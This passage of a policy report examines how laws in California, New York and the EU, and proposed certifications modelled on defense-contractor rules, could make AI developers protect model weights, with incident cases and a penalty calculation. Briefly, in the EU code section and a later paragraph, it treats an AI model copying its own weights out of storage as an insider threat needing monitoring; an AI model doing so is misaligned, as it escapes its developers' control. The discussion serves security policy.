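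The penalty for breaking a promise may also depend on which document contains it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to do so under California's AI safety law. Anthropic says this framework covers how it protects weights, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A lie about managing catastrophic risk is illegal in either document. But if Anthropic only fails to keep a promise, the penalty for violating a framework would most clearly apply if the promise was in the compliance framework.

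The law gives some employees a way to report false statements. A developer may not retaliate against employees whose job covers the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter, but they need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The NISPOM's rules on the insider threat official have no such exception.

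### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal alert. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not yet bind anyone in December 2026.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's item on weight security almost word for word. But it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" weight security, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A sentence such as "we take a risk-based approach to securing weights" might just satisfy California's wording but would be harder to defend under New York's.

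New York's rules on redactions and false statements match California's, and no officer has to sign the framework. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The office that will administer the Act is part of the Department of Financial Services, which penalized EyeMed and Robinhood Crypto over their cybersecurity certifications. The department has years of experience with signed declarations, but the Act does not extend the department's certification rule to AI developers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years covering their names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not their security. The office can issue further rules, and the Act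 expressly allows it to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It is less clear whether the office could also require an executive's signature.

### The European code of practice

The European Union asks for much more detail. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage serious risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined.

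Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, each developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These attackers must include insiders and outside teams of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The outside teams closely match RAND's third group. An AI model that copies its own weights out of storage also counts as an insider threat.

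The developer then adopts a list of security measures, or alternatives that achieve the same aims. They include:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage
- encryption of the weights in storage and during transport
- a check at least every six months on which people and software have access
- background checks on staff who could gain access to unreleased weights

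An inspector could test several of these in an afternoon, for example by picking ten machines that hold weights and checking whether they are in the register.

The developer must describe in a report on each model its security goal, its security measures and how they meet that goal. It must also explain how far its security aligns with relevant standards or guidance, such as RAND's. The European AI Office, part of the Commission, receives the report without redactions unless a national security law requires them. The public gets a shorter version, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Limiting publication in this way answers the objection that detailed statements help attackers, but the AI Office then has to guard the reports.

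The code does not require a named executive to certify the report. It suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development, a separation the NISPOM lacks. The outside checks are weaker, because a developer needs independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate," and in practice the company judges its own expertise. A company that overrates its security team would probably skip the review.

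The security commitment also exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download. This makes sense, since few people would steal a model worse than one they could get for free.

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground is intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. That clause begins with the Commission's requests for information, so a developer could argue that it does not cover an error in a report that nobody requested. The Commission might then have to show that the error broke another part of the Act. Its power to enforce these rules began on August 2, 2026, so there has been little time for cases.

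| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| What the developer must state about weights | Its approach to securing unreleased weights | The same, in detail | Its security goal, its measures and how they meet the goal |
| Officer who must sign | None | None | None |
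| Who sees the evidence | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The AI Office, almost without redactions |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue. The European maximum would be about $300 million. Even if California rarely lost a case, a $1 million fine would hardly affect a large developer's budget, so the bad publicity would probably matter more.

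### The signed statement in SB 1047

The California Legislature passed *SB 1047* in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill's final text would have required each developer of a covered model to send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of a model's release.

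The statement would have covered security because the same section required reasonable protections against unauthorized access to the model, including by sophisticated attackers. It would have been a claim of compliance, like New York's cybersecurity certification and unlike the NISPOM certification. But a claim of "reasonable" protections is about as hard to disprove as a claim of "appropriate corrective actions."

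The most useful part was a description of how the signer had checked the statement. The developer would have had to list the materials the officer reviewed, describe any tests that supported the statement, and give contact details for outsiders who had helped validate it. An officer who had read only a two-page summary would have had to admit it or lie about a specific fact. The attorney general could also have contacted the outsiders. The NISPOM requires no such description from a senior management official.

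SB 1047 would also have required a yearly independent audit, with a signed report, starting in January 2026. The attorney general could have asked for unredacted copies of the report and the safety plan. The developer would still have chosen and hired the auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The limit rose to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. A false statement that harmed nobody appears to have carried no fixed fine, although the attorney general could have asked a court for an order or damages. A stricter earlier draft would have required the officer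 to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, according to the California Legislature's summary.

In his veto message, Newsom mainly objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and not by how people used them. He did not single out the signature, but the legislature still left it out of SB 53. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits every year from 2030, a delay meant to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to *SB 53*, a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The shortage of cybersecurity assessors for defense contractors suggests that the delay was sensible, but the legislature dropped the audit requirement from the final law.

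### Federal proposals

Congress had not passed a federal counterpart by early December 2026. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to an inspection because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but evaluators who test what a model can do would not necessarily check who can copy it. The reported outlines of the three proposals do not include a yearly certification by an officer, though the full texts might.

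The federal testing framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary and gives the government access to top models before release. The Information's "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (November 2026) reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so the public can't tell whether the framework includes any check on how developers store model weights.

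### Security failures that test the statements

Model weights have already leaked at least twice. In March 2023, a copy of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on an online forum about a week after Meta started offering the weights to approved researchers. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. In both cases, the developer had given the weights to people outside the company, so a statement that it guarded its own computers well could have been true despite the leak.

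The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told employees but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. A cleared contractor must report to the government any intrusion into its classified network.

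The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, is closer to what an insider threat program is meant to detect. Ding copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers into a notes application, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, according to the Justice Department. Another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. As with the radar engineer, the clues were in separate records. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

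In April 2026, news outlets reported that people had gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, through an outside vendor's systems. The incident suggests that developers' statements about protecting weights can leave out contractors and vendors, who may have access to a model that the developer considers too dangerous for general release. It doesn't show that such a statement was false, because using a model without permission is different from copying its weights, which Anthropic couldn't reverse by cutting off a user's access.

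No court or regulator is known to have found a developer's security declaration false as a result of these five incidents. The lack of such findings is only weak evidence that the declarations are accurate, because in most of the incidents the declarations of the time either did not cover what failed or were too general to contradict. Similarly, no one challenged LOGZONE's perfect cybersecurity score until government assessors visited.

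A future theft of weights might not become public either. Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and under the RAISE Act they will have 72 hours. Both definitions include unauthorized access to the weights or their removal, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury." If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under that part of either definition. The European code is stricter and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

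In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested a definition that would drop the condition about injury and count any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights. This would close the most obvious gap, but it would still not cover outsiders who use a model without permission and without taking its weights.

### Developers with facility clearances

Some AI developers also work for the Defense Department, so the NISPOM may already cover them. No public register lists facility clearances, and outsiders usually have to infer from contracts who holds one. In December 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle won places on a Defense Department cloud contract that extends to Secret and Top Secret work, so some part of each company must have a clearance. However, a clearance belongs to a particular legal entity, and a company's government subsidiary may hold one while its AI laboratory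 does not.

Whether the specialist developers hold clearances is harder to establish. The Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, but a defense contract does not by itself require a clearance. Running a model on a classified network doesn't prove that its developer is cleared either, because a government agency or a cleared cloud company can operate the network and load the model onto it without the developer's staff seeing anything classified.

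Suppose a developer holds a clearance and installs a model on its own classified network. The NISPOM's rules apply to that network and so protect the copy of the weights on it. If the developer trains that copy further on classified data, the resulting weights may be classified. But an identical copy of the original weights in the company's commercial data center is ordinary company property under the NISPOM, so the senior management official can truthfully certify the self-inspection even if no one has inspected that data center.

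The insider threat program would cover only part of the risk. The NISPOM counts only cleared personnel as insiders, which leaves out a researcher who has no personal clearance but can copy the commercial weights. If a cleared employee stole unclassified weights, the theft would count as an insider threat only if it could harm national security. Theft of a very capable model may well meet that test, but the regulation does not mention model weights, and a company could reasonably conclude that its duty covers only its classified work.

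## Adapting the certification to AI developers

Congress could require AI developers to inspect their own security every year and have an executive certify the result. The NISPOM's signature requirement would be much easier to copy than the conditions that make it effective. Contractors must follow detailed rules, and the senior management official who signs knows that inspectors can read the report and that the government can end the company's classified work.

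### Which conditions carry over

| Condition | Cleared contractors | AI developers in late 2026 | Could a new law supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed written standard | The NISPOM | No agreed list of controls | Yes, in stages |
| Government ownership | The government owns or controls the information | The company owns the weights | No, apart from narrow exceptions |
| Clearance the government can withdraw | Yes | Only for classified work | Yes, as a license or a condition of federal sales |
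| Inspectors with a right of entry | Yes | Not for commercial weights | Yes |
| Mandatory incident reports | Yes, including suspected losses | Partly | Yes |
| Vetted staff | Government clearances | Companies' own checks | Partly |

The lack of a security standard is the most urgent problem, because without one the signer decides what counts as secure. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared the 126 measures in RAND's security levels 2 to 4 with five existing standards and guides. They found no explicit standard for several critical measures, such as monitoring how people and software use the model weights, simulating attempts to steal them, and vetting investors. One draft, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, starts from the Defense Department's requirements for cloud companies that handle Secret information and adds controls to reach RAND's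 top level, but it still contains placeholders.

A first standard could be set lower. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimate that developers could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years with private money, but that level 5 would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies. (Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers.) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar progression, in which companies first tell the government how they protect their weights and the rules become stricter later. By its assessment, no company had reached level 3 as of 2025, so the first certifications might mostly list unmet requirements.

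A certification law could not give the government ownership of the information being protected. The government owns the secrets it lends to contractors, so it can set the terms and take them back, but a developer's weights are the developer's property. Some nuclear information is a narrow exception, because it is secret from the moment anyone creates it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that this doctrine may well apply to AI. The doctrine might restrict what a model reveals about nuclear weapons, but it would be a poor basis for protecting every advanced model's weights.

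The government's lack of ownership changes the justification for the rules more than how they would work. Nuclear plants are a better precedent on this point. The government doesn't own most reactors, but it licenses and inspects them because an accident or sabotage could hurt people outside the company.

Developers don't need a license to train or sell a model, so the government has no equivalent of a facility clearance to withdraw, but it does have other leverage. In June 2026, a government directive led Anthropic to suspend access for all customers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. The dispute concerned a possible way around a model's safeguards, not theft of its weights. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system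 in practice. But while a contractor can read in the regulation why it could lose its clearance, a developer can't know in advance which security failures would bring an improvised order, so the threat gives it little guidance about what to fix.

Contractors accept inspectors as a condition of their clearances. For AI developers, Congress would have to create a right of entry that also covers the cloud companies whose data centers hold many of the model weights. Otherwise, inspectors could enter a developer's offices but might not be able to inspect the machines that store its weights.

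Incident reporting would be the easiest condition to put in place, since it doesn't depend on a finished standard or a team of inspectors. California's existing reporting duty covers stolen model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. S. 4656, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover attempts to copy weights out of a company and foreign adversaries' use of insiders. Cleared defense contractors must report a suspicious approach even if nothing is lost. The same rule would make sense for AI developers because one spy may approach employees at several companies.

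### What is easier with AI developers

There are very few AI developers to oversee. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, has six members, according to its executive director's statement to Congress (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even if a certification rule covered ten companies, that would be far fewer than DCSA's 12,500 facilities.

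Suppose each inspection took 20 specialists six weeks. Ten inspections a year would take 1,200 person-weeks, which is the work of about 26 full-time inspectors at 46 weeks a year each. DCSA's industrial security workforce was 479 in fiscal year 2025. The government could therefore afford enough staff to inspect every leading developer every year, but it might struggle to hire them because the developers want the same specialists and can pay them more.

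Developers also have a commercial reason to guard their weights, because losing them means losing the product itself. Losing a government secret hurts a contractor less directly, by putting its contracts at risk.

This incentive is limited. Gekker and colleagues point out that each extra layer of protection costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public. A developer might sensibly spend enough on security to stop a criminal gang but decide that stopping a foreign intelligence service is too expensive. Mitch and colleagues add that companies racing to release better models may cut corners on security if they think their competitors are doing the same.

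### Proposals that borrow from the clearance system

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold comes close to proposing the NISPOM for AI. He would leave low-risk models unregulated but impose "something closer to military-grade governance" on the most dangerous. Developers of those models would need government-audited data centers, and their staff would need federal vetting, clearances and insider threat awareness programs. The models and the methods for building them would become state secrets. Arnold does not propose that an executive certify that the developer meets these requirements.

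Leading AI developers have already promised one part of the package. Their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House included "a robust insider threat detection program," according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They also promised to limit access to weights to people whose jobs require it. Such a promise resembles the programs that DCSA's inspectors complain exist only on paper, because nobody outside the company can test whether the program works.

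Congress has gone further for military suppliers. Section 1513 of the defense policy law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover insider threats, continuous monitoring and incident reporting, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025). The department must then add the framework to its procurement rules and the CMMC program, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). That would give some developers a written standard and a contract that depends on meeting it. But with CMMC's outside assessments on hold, a new AI standard could rely on self-assessment too.

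*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that the government should adapt the measures it uses for cleared people, such as continuous vetting and activity monitoring, to AI models with similar access. The comparison is imperfect because a model has no debts or foreign relatives to investigate, but activity monitoring carries over much better. If an AI agent can read the folder that holds the weights, the company should log what the agent does there, as it would for an engineer.

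#### Foreign staff

The main objection to clearance-style vetting is that AI companies depend heavily on researchers born abroad. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could help vet staff:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full security clearances | The deepest checks, followed by continuous vetting | Open only to US citizens |
| A tailored background investigation | Could cover foreign nationals, and the company makes the final decision | Needs new legal authority and procedures |
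| Pass-or-fail screening against government databases | Quick and reveals little about the employee | Finds only people the government already suspects |

Chemical plants used the screening method until the law behind it expired in 2023. The screening identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to the plants. Screening can therefore catch some people, but an intelligence service would presumably recruit someone with a clean record.

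The tailored investigation seems the best fit for AI developers. Citizenship is a crude guide to loyalty, as the case of the American-born Julius Rosenberg shows, and a rule that excluded foreign researchers could send some of them to work for foreign competitors. A company can also reduce the number of investigations by limiting who can copy the model weights. If 150 of its 4,000 employees can copy them, it needs to investigate only those 150. Investigating even that many would take time and intrude on their privacy. DCSA already has a large backlog of investigations, and California limits what employers can ask applicants about criminal history.

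#### Open research

Arnold's plan to classify methods as well as models would restrict what researchers could publish and discuss with colleagues abroad. Arnold has written extensively about the harm of excessive government secrecy, and would apply the strictest rules only to high-risk models. But researchers often can't tell in advance which methods will produce high-risk models, so a careful company might withhold much more research than the rules required.

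A certification limited to weights avoids most of this problem. Researchers could still publish a training method while the company guarded the weights that the method produced. The duty should end when a developer deliberately releases a model's weights to the public, because anyone can then download them.

### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues compared the NISP and other US security rules for sensitive assets such as nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electric grid and health records. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. From this research they developed four options for AI and rated each one.

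| Option | Who must comply | Main checks | Security achieved | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law setting security standards | All developers of high-risk models | Government inspections and staged attacks | High | Heavy |
| Authorization to supply federal agencies | Developers that want federal business | Accredited outside assessors | Medium | Medium |
| An industry certificate | Developers that join a consortium | Auditors the consortium accredits | Medium-low | Light |
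| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | No common check | Low | Light |

These ratings are informed judgments. The researchers found too little public data on companies' security to draw firm conclusions about which existing regime protects best, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI developers.

Federal authorization is the option closest to the NISP because a company accepts the rules in return for government work. A contractor that depends on classified contracts has a stronger reason to accept them than a large AI developer does. The Defense Department's 2025 AI contracts were worth up to $200 million each, which is 2% of one year's revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion. If the security rules cost more than the federal work was worth, the developer could give up that work.

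RAND rates a law as the best option for security because it could cover every high-risk developer. In RAND's example, developers of the smallest models, who have the least to steal, would certify their own compliance, while those that used more than 10^26 computing operations would face regular audits and government attempts to break in.

The experience of the Department of Health and Human Services supports this caution. The department at first relied mainly on health care companies to assess their own protection of patient records, and it found widespread noncompliance when it began auditing a sample of them. But passing a law doesn't guarantee enough inspectors to enforce it. The department's investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose. An AI regulator with a strong statute and six employees would probably do worse than RAND's "high" rating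 suggests.

### The case for outside auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework." They don't think publishing more information would solve the problem, because many details of a company's security should stay secret and take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors to see the confidential evidence and publish their conclusions.

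The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice and depends heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material and examines the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and only level 4 would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

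In the near term, an auditor could catch an honest mistake but might miss a server that the company had hidden. If the executive also certifies that the auditor saw every system holding weights, hiding one makes the certification false, and an employee who knows about the hidden server can report it. The audit also helps the executive, who would otherwise depend on the security team's account of its own work.

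Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as software and models change. An annual certification has the same weakness. The software attestation form addressed this by requiring producers to tell agencies when a statement stopped being true, and an AI certification could do the same.

Private auditors would bring expertise that the government may lack, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely on government alone. But an auditor who needs the developer's business may go easy on it, as happened in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body to audit the auditors. They also call for urgent work on new ways of paying auditors. Several contributors to their paper work for organizations that test AI systems, so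 they have some interest in a larger market for such work.

Audits will always cost money, and a company that pays for a thorough one may fall behind a competitor that doesn't. That is a good reason to require audits of all the leading developers if they are required of any.

### The case for self-regulation

Supporters of a lighter approach argue that AI companies already have the money, expertise and motive to protect their models. They also argue that strict rules would add costs that small developers might not be able to afford, and could slow American companies while Chinese ones went ahead.

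The objection about cost is weakest for the largest developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* already recommends regular assessments of security controls, so a company that follows that advice already does much of the work of a self-inspection. The extra cost would come mainly from adding controls and spending time with inspectors. The objection is stronger for small developers, but a rule could exempt them until they train a model valuable enough to be a target for theft.

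Supporters have a stronger argument about speed. An independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. Guidance that old would be nearly useless for AI. Meserole told Congress that building on existing information-sharing channels would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions, but that advice concerned warnings about threats, and Meserole took no position on inspections or certifications. Speed is also a reason to let a regulator revise the list of controls every year instead of fixing it in a statute.

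Secrecy is also a serious concern because a regulator's file of weaknesses would attract spies, just as a central collection of contractors' reports would. Meserole also asked for clarity about when sensitive information that companies volunteer to agencies might become public. Without a firm answer, a company's lawyers would probably advise it to write as little as possible.

### A draft certification

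Suppose a developer has two advanced models and a regulator has published a standard with 140 controls. Its certification might read:

1. From March 2 to April 10, we inspected every system that stores or runs the weights of our two most capable models, including systems at our cloud providers, against version 1 of the standard.
2. We tested all 140 controls. We found 131 in place and nine missing or incomplete.
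3. Our security staff detected 10 of 12 staged attempts to copy weights.
4. The attached report explains how we tested the controls. It describes the nine weaknesses and the two missed attempts, and gives an interim measure, a responsible manager and a completion date for each.
5. We know of no other serious weakness. We will tell the regulator within 72 hours if any of these statements stops being true.

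Each part of this draft has a reasonable alternative.

The certification could require a fixed list of controls or a goal, such as stopping a leading state hacking agency. A fixed list makes a false statement easier to prove. A goal lets the company choose its methods, adapts better to new technology and discourages box-ticking, but nobody can prove in advance that an attack would fail. The payment card industry has a sensible compromise, in which a company can replace a listed control if it shows that the substitute achieves the same purpose. The systems covered should include backups and computers at outside vendors, because a thief will look for the least protected copy.

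The chief executive and the head of security should both sign the certification, as New York's cybersecurity rule requires. The alternative is a single signature, as under the NISPOM, which would make it clearer who was responsible. In a conglomerate, the head of the AI division may be the better signer, provided that person can approve the security budget and delay a model's release.

The company could certify only that an inspection took place, as contractors do, without reporting the results. That would reveal less to an attacker, but the regulator couldn't tell a careful inspection from a careless one. If the company reported numerical results, the regulator could compare one year with the next and check a sample. The company would also have a reason to choose easy tests, so the regulator should design some of the 12 staged thefts itself. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model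 Use* (2026) suggests further evidence about staff, including a summary of background checks for high-risk roles and any cases of employees ignoring security rules, whether or not they meant harm. If a large company reports no such cases, it probably isn't looking for them.

A stricter version of the certification would forbid anyone to sign until all 140 controls were in place. That would press managers to fix problems, but it would also discourage inspectors from finding them. Under the draft, a company pays no fine for a weakness if it discloses it, controls it in the meantime, and fixes it by the deadline. RAND's example allows 90 days for moderate problems and 30 for critical ones. A company that reports the same weakness two years in a row should lose this protection.

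The company would send its self-inspection report to the regulator in confidence, and the law would exempt it from public records requests. The regulator could publish combined results for all developers, although with only ten companies, readers might guess which one had failed a test. One alternative is to publish each report with redactions, as California does with safety frameworks. Customers and researchers would learn more, but companies would write less candidly. Another alternative is to leave the report with the company, as the NISPOM does, and have inspectors read it there, which is safer if the regulator can't protect its own computers.

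Government inspectors would visit every developer each year and recheck a random sample of the controls without telling the company which ones. Private auditors could do the same work if the regulator assigned them and a common fund paid them. Inspecting only some developers each year would be cheaper but would require much larger penalties.

### How large a penalty would have to be

In a hypothetical case, one of the 140 controls costs $20 million. A developer could save that money by skipping the control and certifying that it is in place. The chance of an inspection is 37%, the share of cleared facilities that DCSA reviewed in fiscal year 2025. If inspectors come, they have a 70% chance of noticing that the control is missing. All of these numbers except the 37% are invented.

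The chance that the developer gets caught is 0.37 × 0.70, or about 26%. Skipping the control stops being profitable when 26% of the penalty is more than $20 million, so the penalty must exceed $20 million ÷ 0.259, or about $77 million. If an inspection is certain, the penalty only has to exceed $20 million ÷ 0.70, or about $29 million.

| Chance of inspection | Penalty needed if inspectors notice 70% of missing controls | Penalty needed if they notice 35% |
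|---|---|---|
| 10% | $286 million | $571 million |
| 37% | $77 million | $154 million |
| 100% | $29 million | $57 million |

Better inspectors are as valuable as more frequent inspections. Doubling the share of missing controls that inspectors notice halves the penalty needed, just as doubling the chance of an inspection does.

California limits the penalty for a single violation to $1 million, so the developer would come out $19 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. New York's $3 million limit for repeat violations will hardly change that.

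The European Union's limit of 3% of revenue is the largest in current AI law. It exceeds $77 million for any developer with revenue above about $2.6 billion, and is $300 million for one with $10 billion. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. A fine of a tenth of the limit would be $30 million for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, which would be enough only if an inspection were certain.

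RAND's example penalties have a similar problem. A developer that repeatedly failed to implement core controls would pay between $500,000 and $10 million, less than it saved by skipping this control. Penalties for the most serious violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, so they could pass $77 million after 14 days. RAND suggests capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2%.

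In RAND's example, the regulator also starts with a repair plan and imposes fines only if the company doesn't carry it out. This is sensible for honest mistakes, but it would give a dishonest developer little reason to install the control before inspectors found the gap. At worst, the developer would pay the $20 million later. The draft certification tries to avoid this. A developer that lists the missing control gets time to install it, but one that knowingly certifies that the control is in place faces the full penalty at once.

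#### What the calculation omits

The calculation treats the fine as the developer's only loss, so it probably overstates the fine needed in some cases. If exposure would also cost the company $50 million in lost customers, a fine of about $27 million would be enough at DCSA's inspection rate. A separate 20% chance that an employee reported the missing control would raise the total chance of getting caught to about 41% and lower the necessary penalty to $49 million.

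Personal liability could matter more than any of these figures. The company keeps the $20 million, but the executive who signs could lose their career or go to prison. Many executives would refuse to sign a false certification even if it was profitable for the company. But the threat works only if prosecutors could prove that the executive knew the control was missing, which is another reason to have the head of security sign as well.

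The calculation leaves out two other factors that would call for a larger penalty. First, some developers who are caught may not pay. If half of them win in court or settle for very little, the penalty has to double to $154 million. Second, managers may misjudge the odds of being caught, and those rushing to release a model may not think about inspectors at all.

Finally, the developer could lose its own weights. Suppose skipping the control raises the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point, and a theft would cost the company $1 billion. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, which halves the gain from skipping the control and lowers the necessary penalty to about $39 million. If skipping it raises the chance by two points, the gain disappears, and a well-run company would install the control without any law. But if the theft would also do $20 billion of harm to other people, a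 one-point increase means an expected public loss of $200 million a year. The control would prevent expected public harm worth ten times its cost, but the company would still save money by skipping it.
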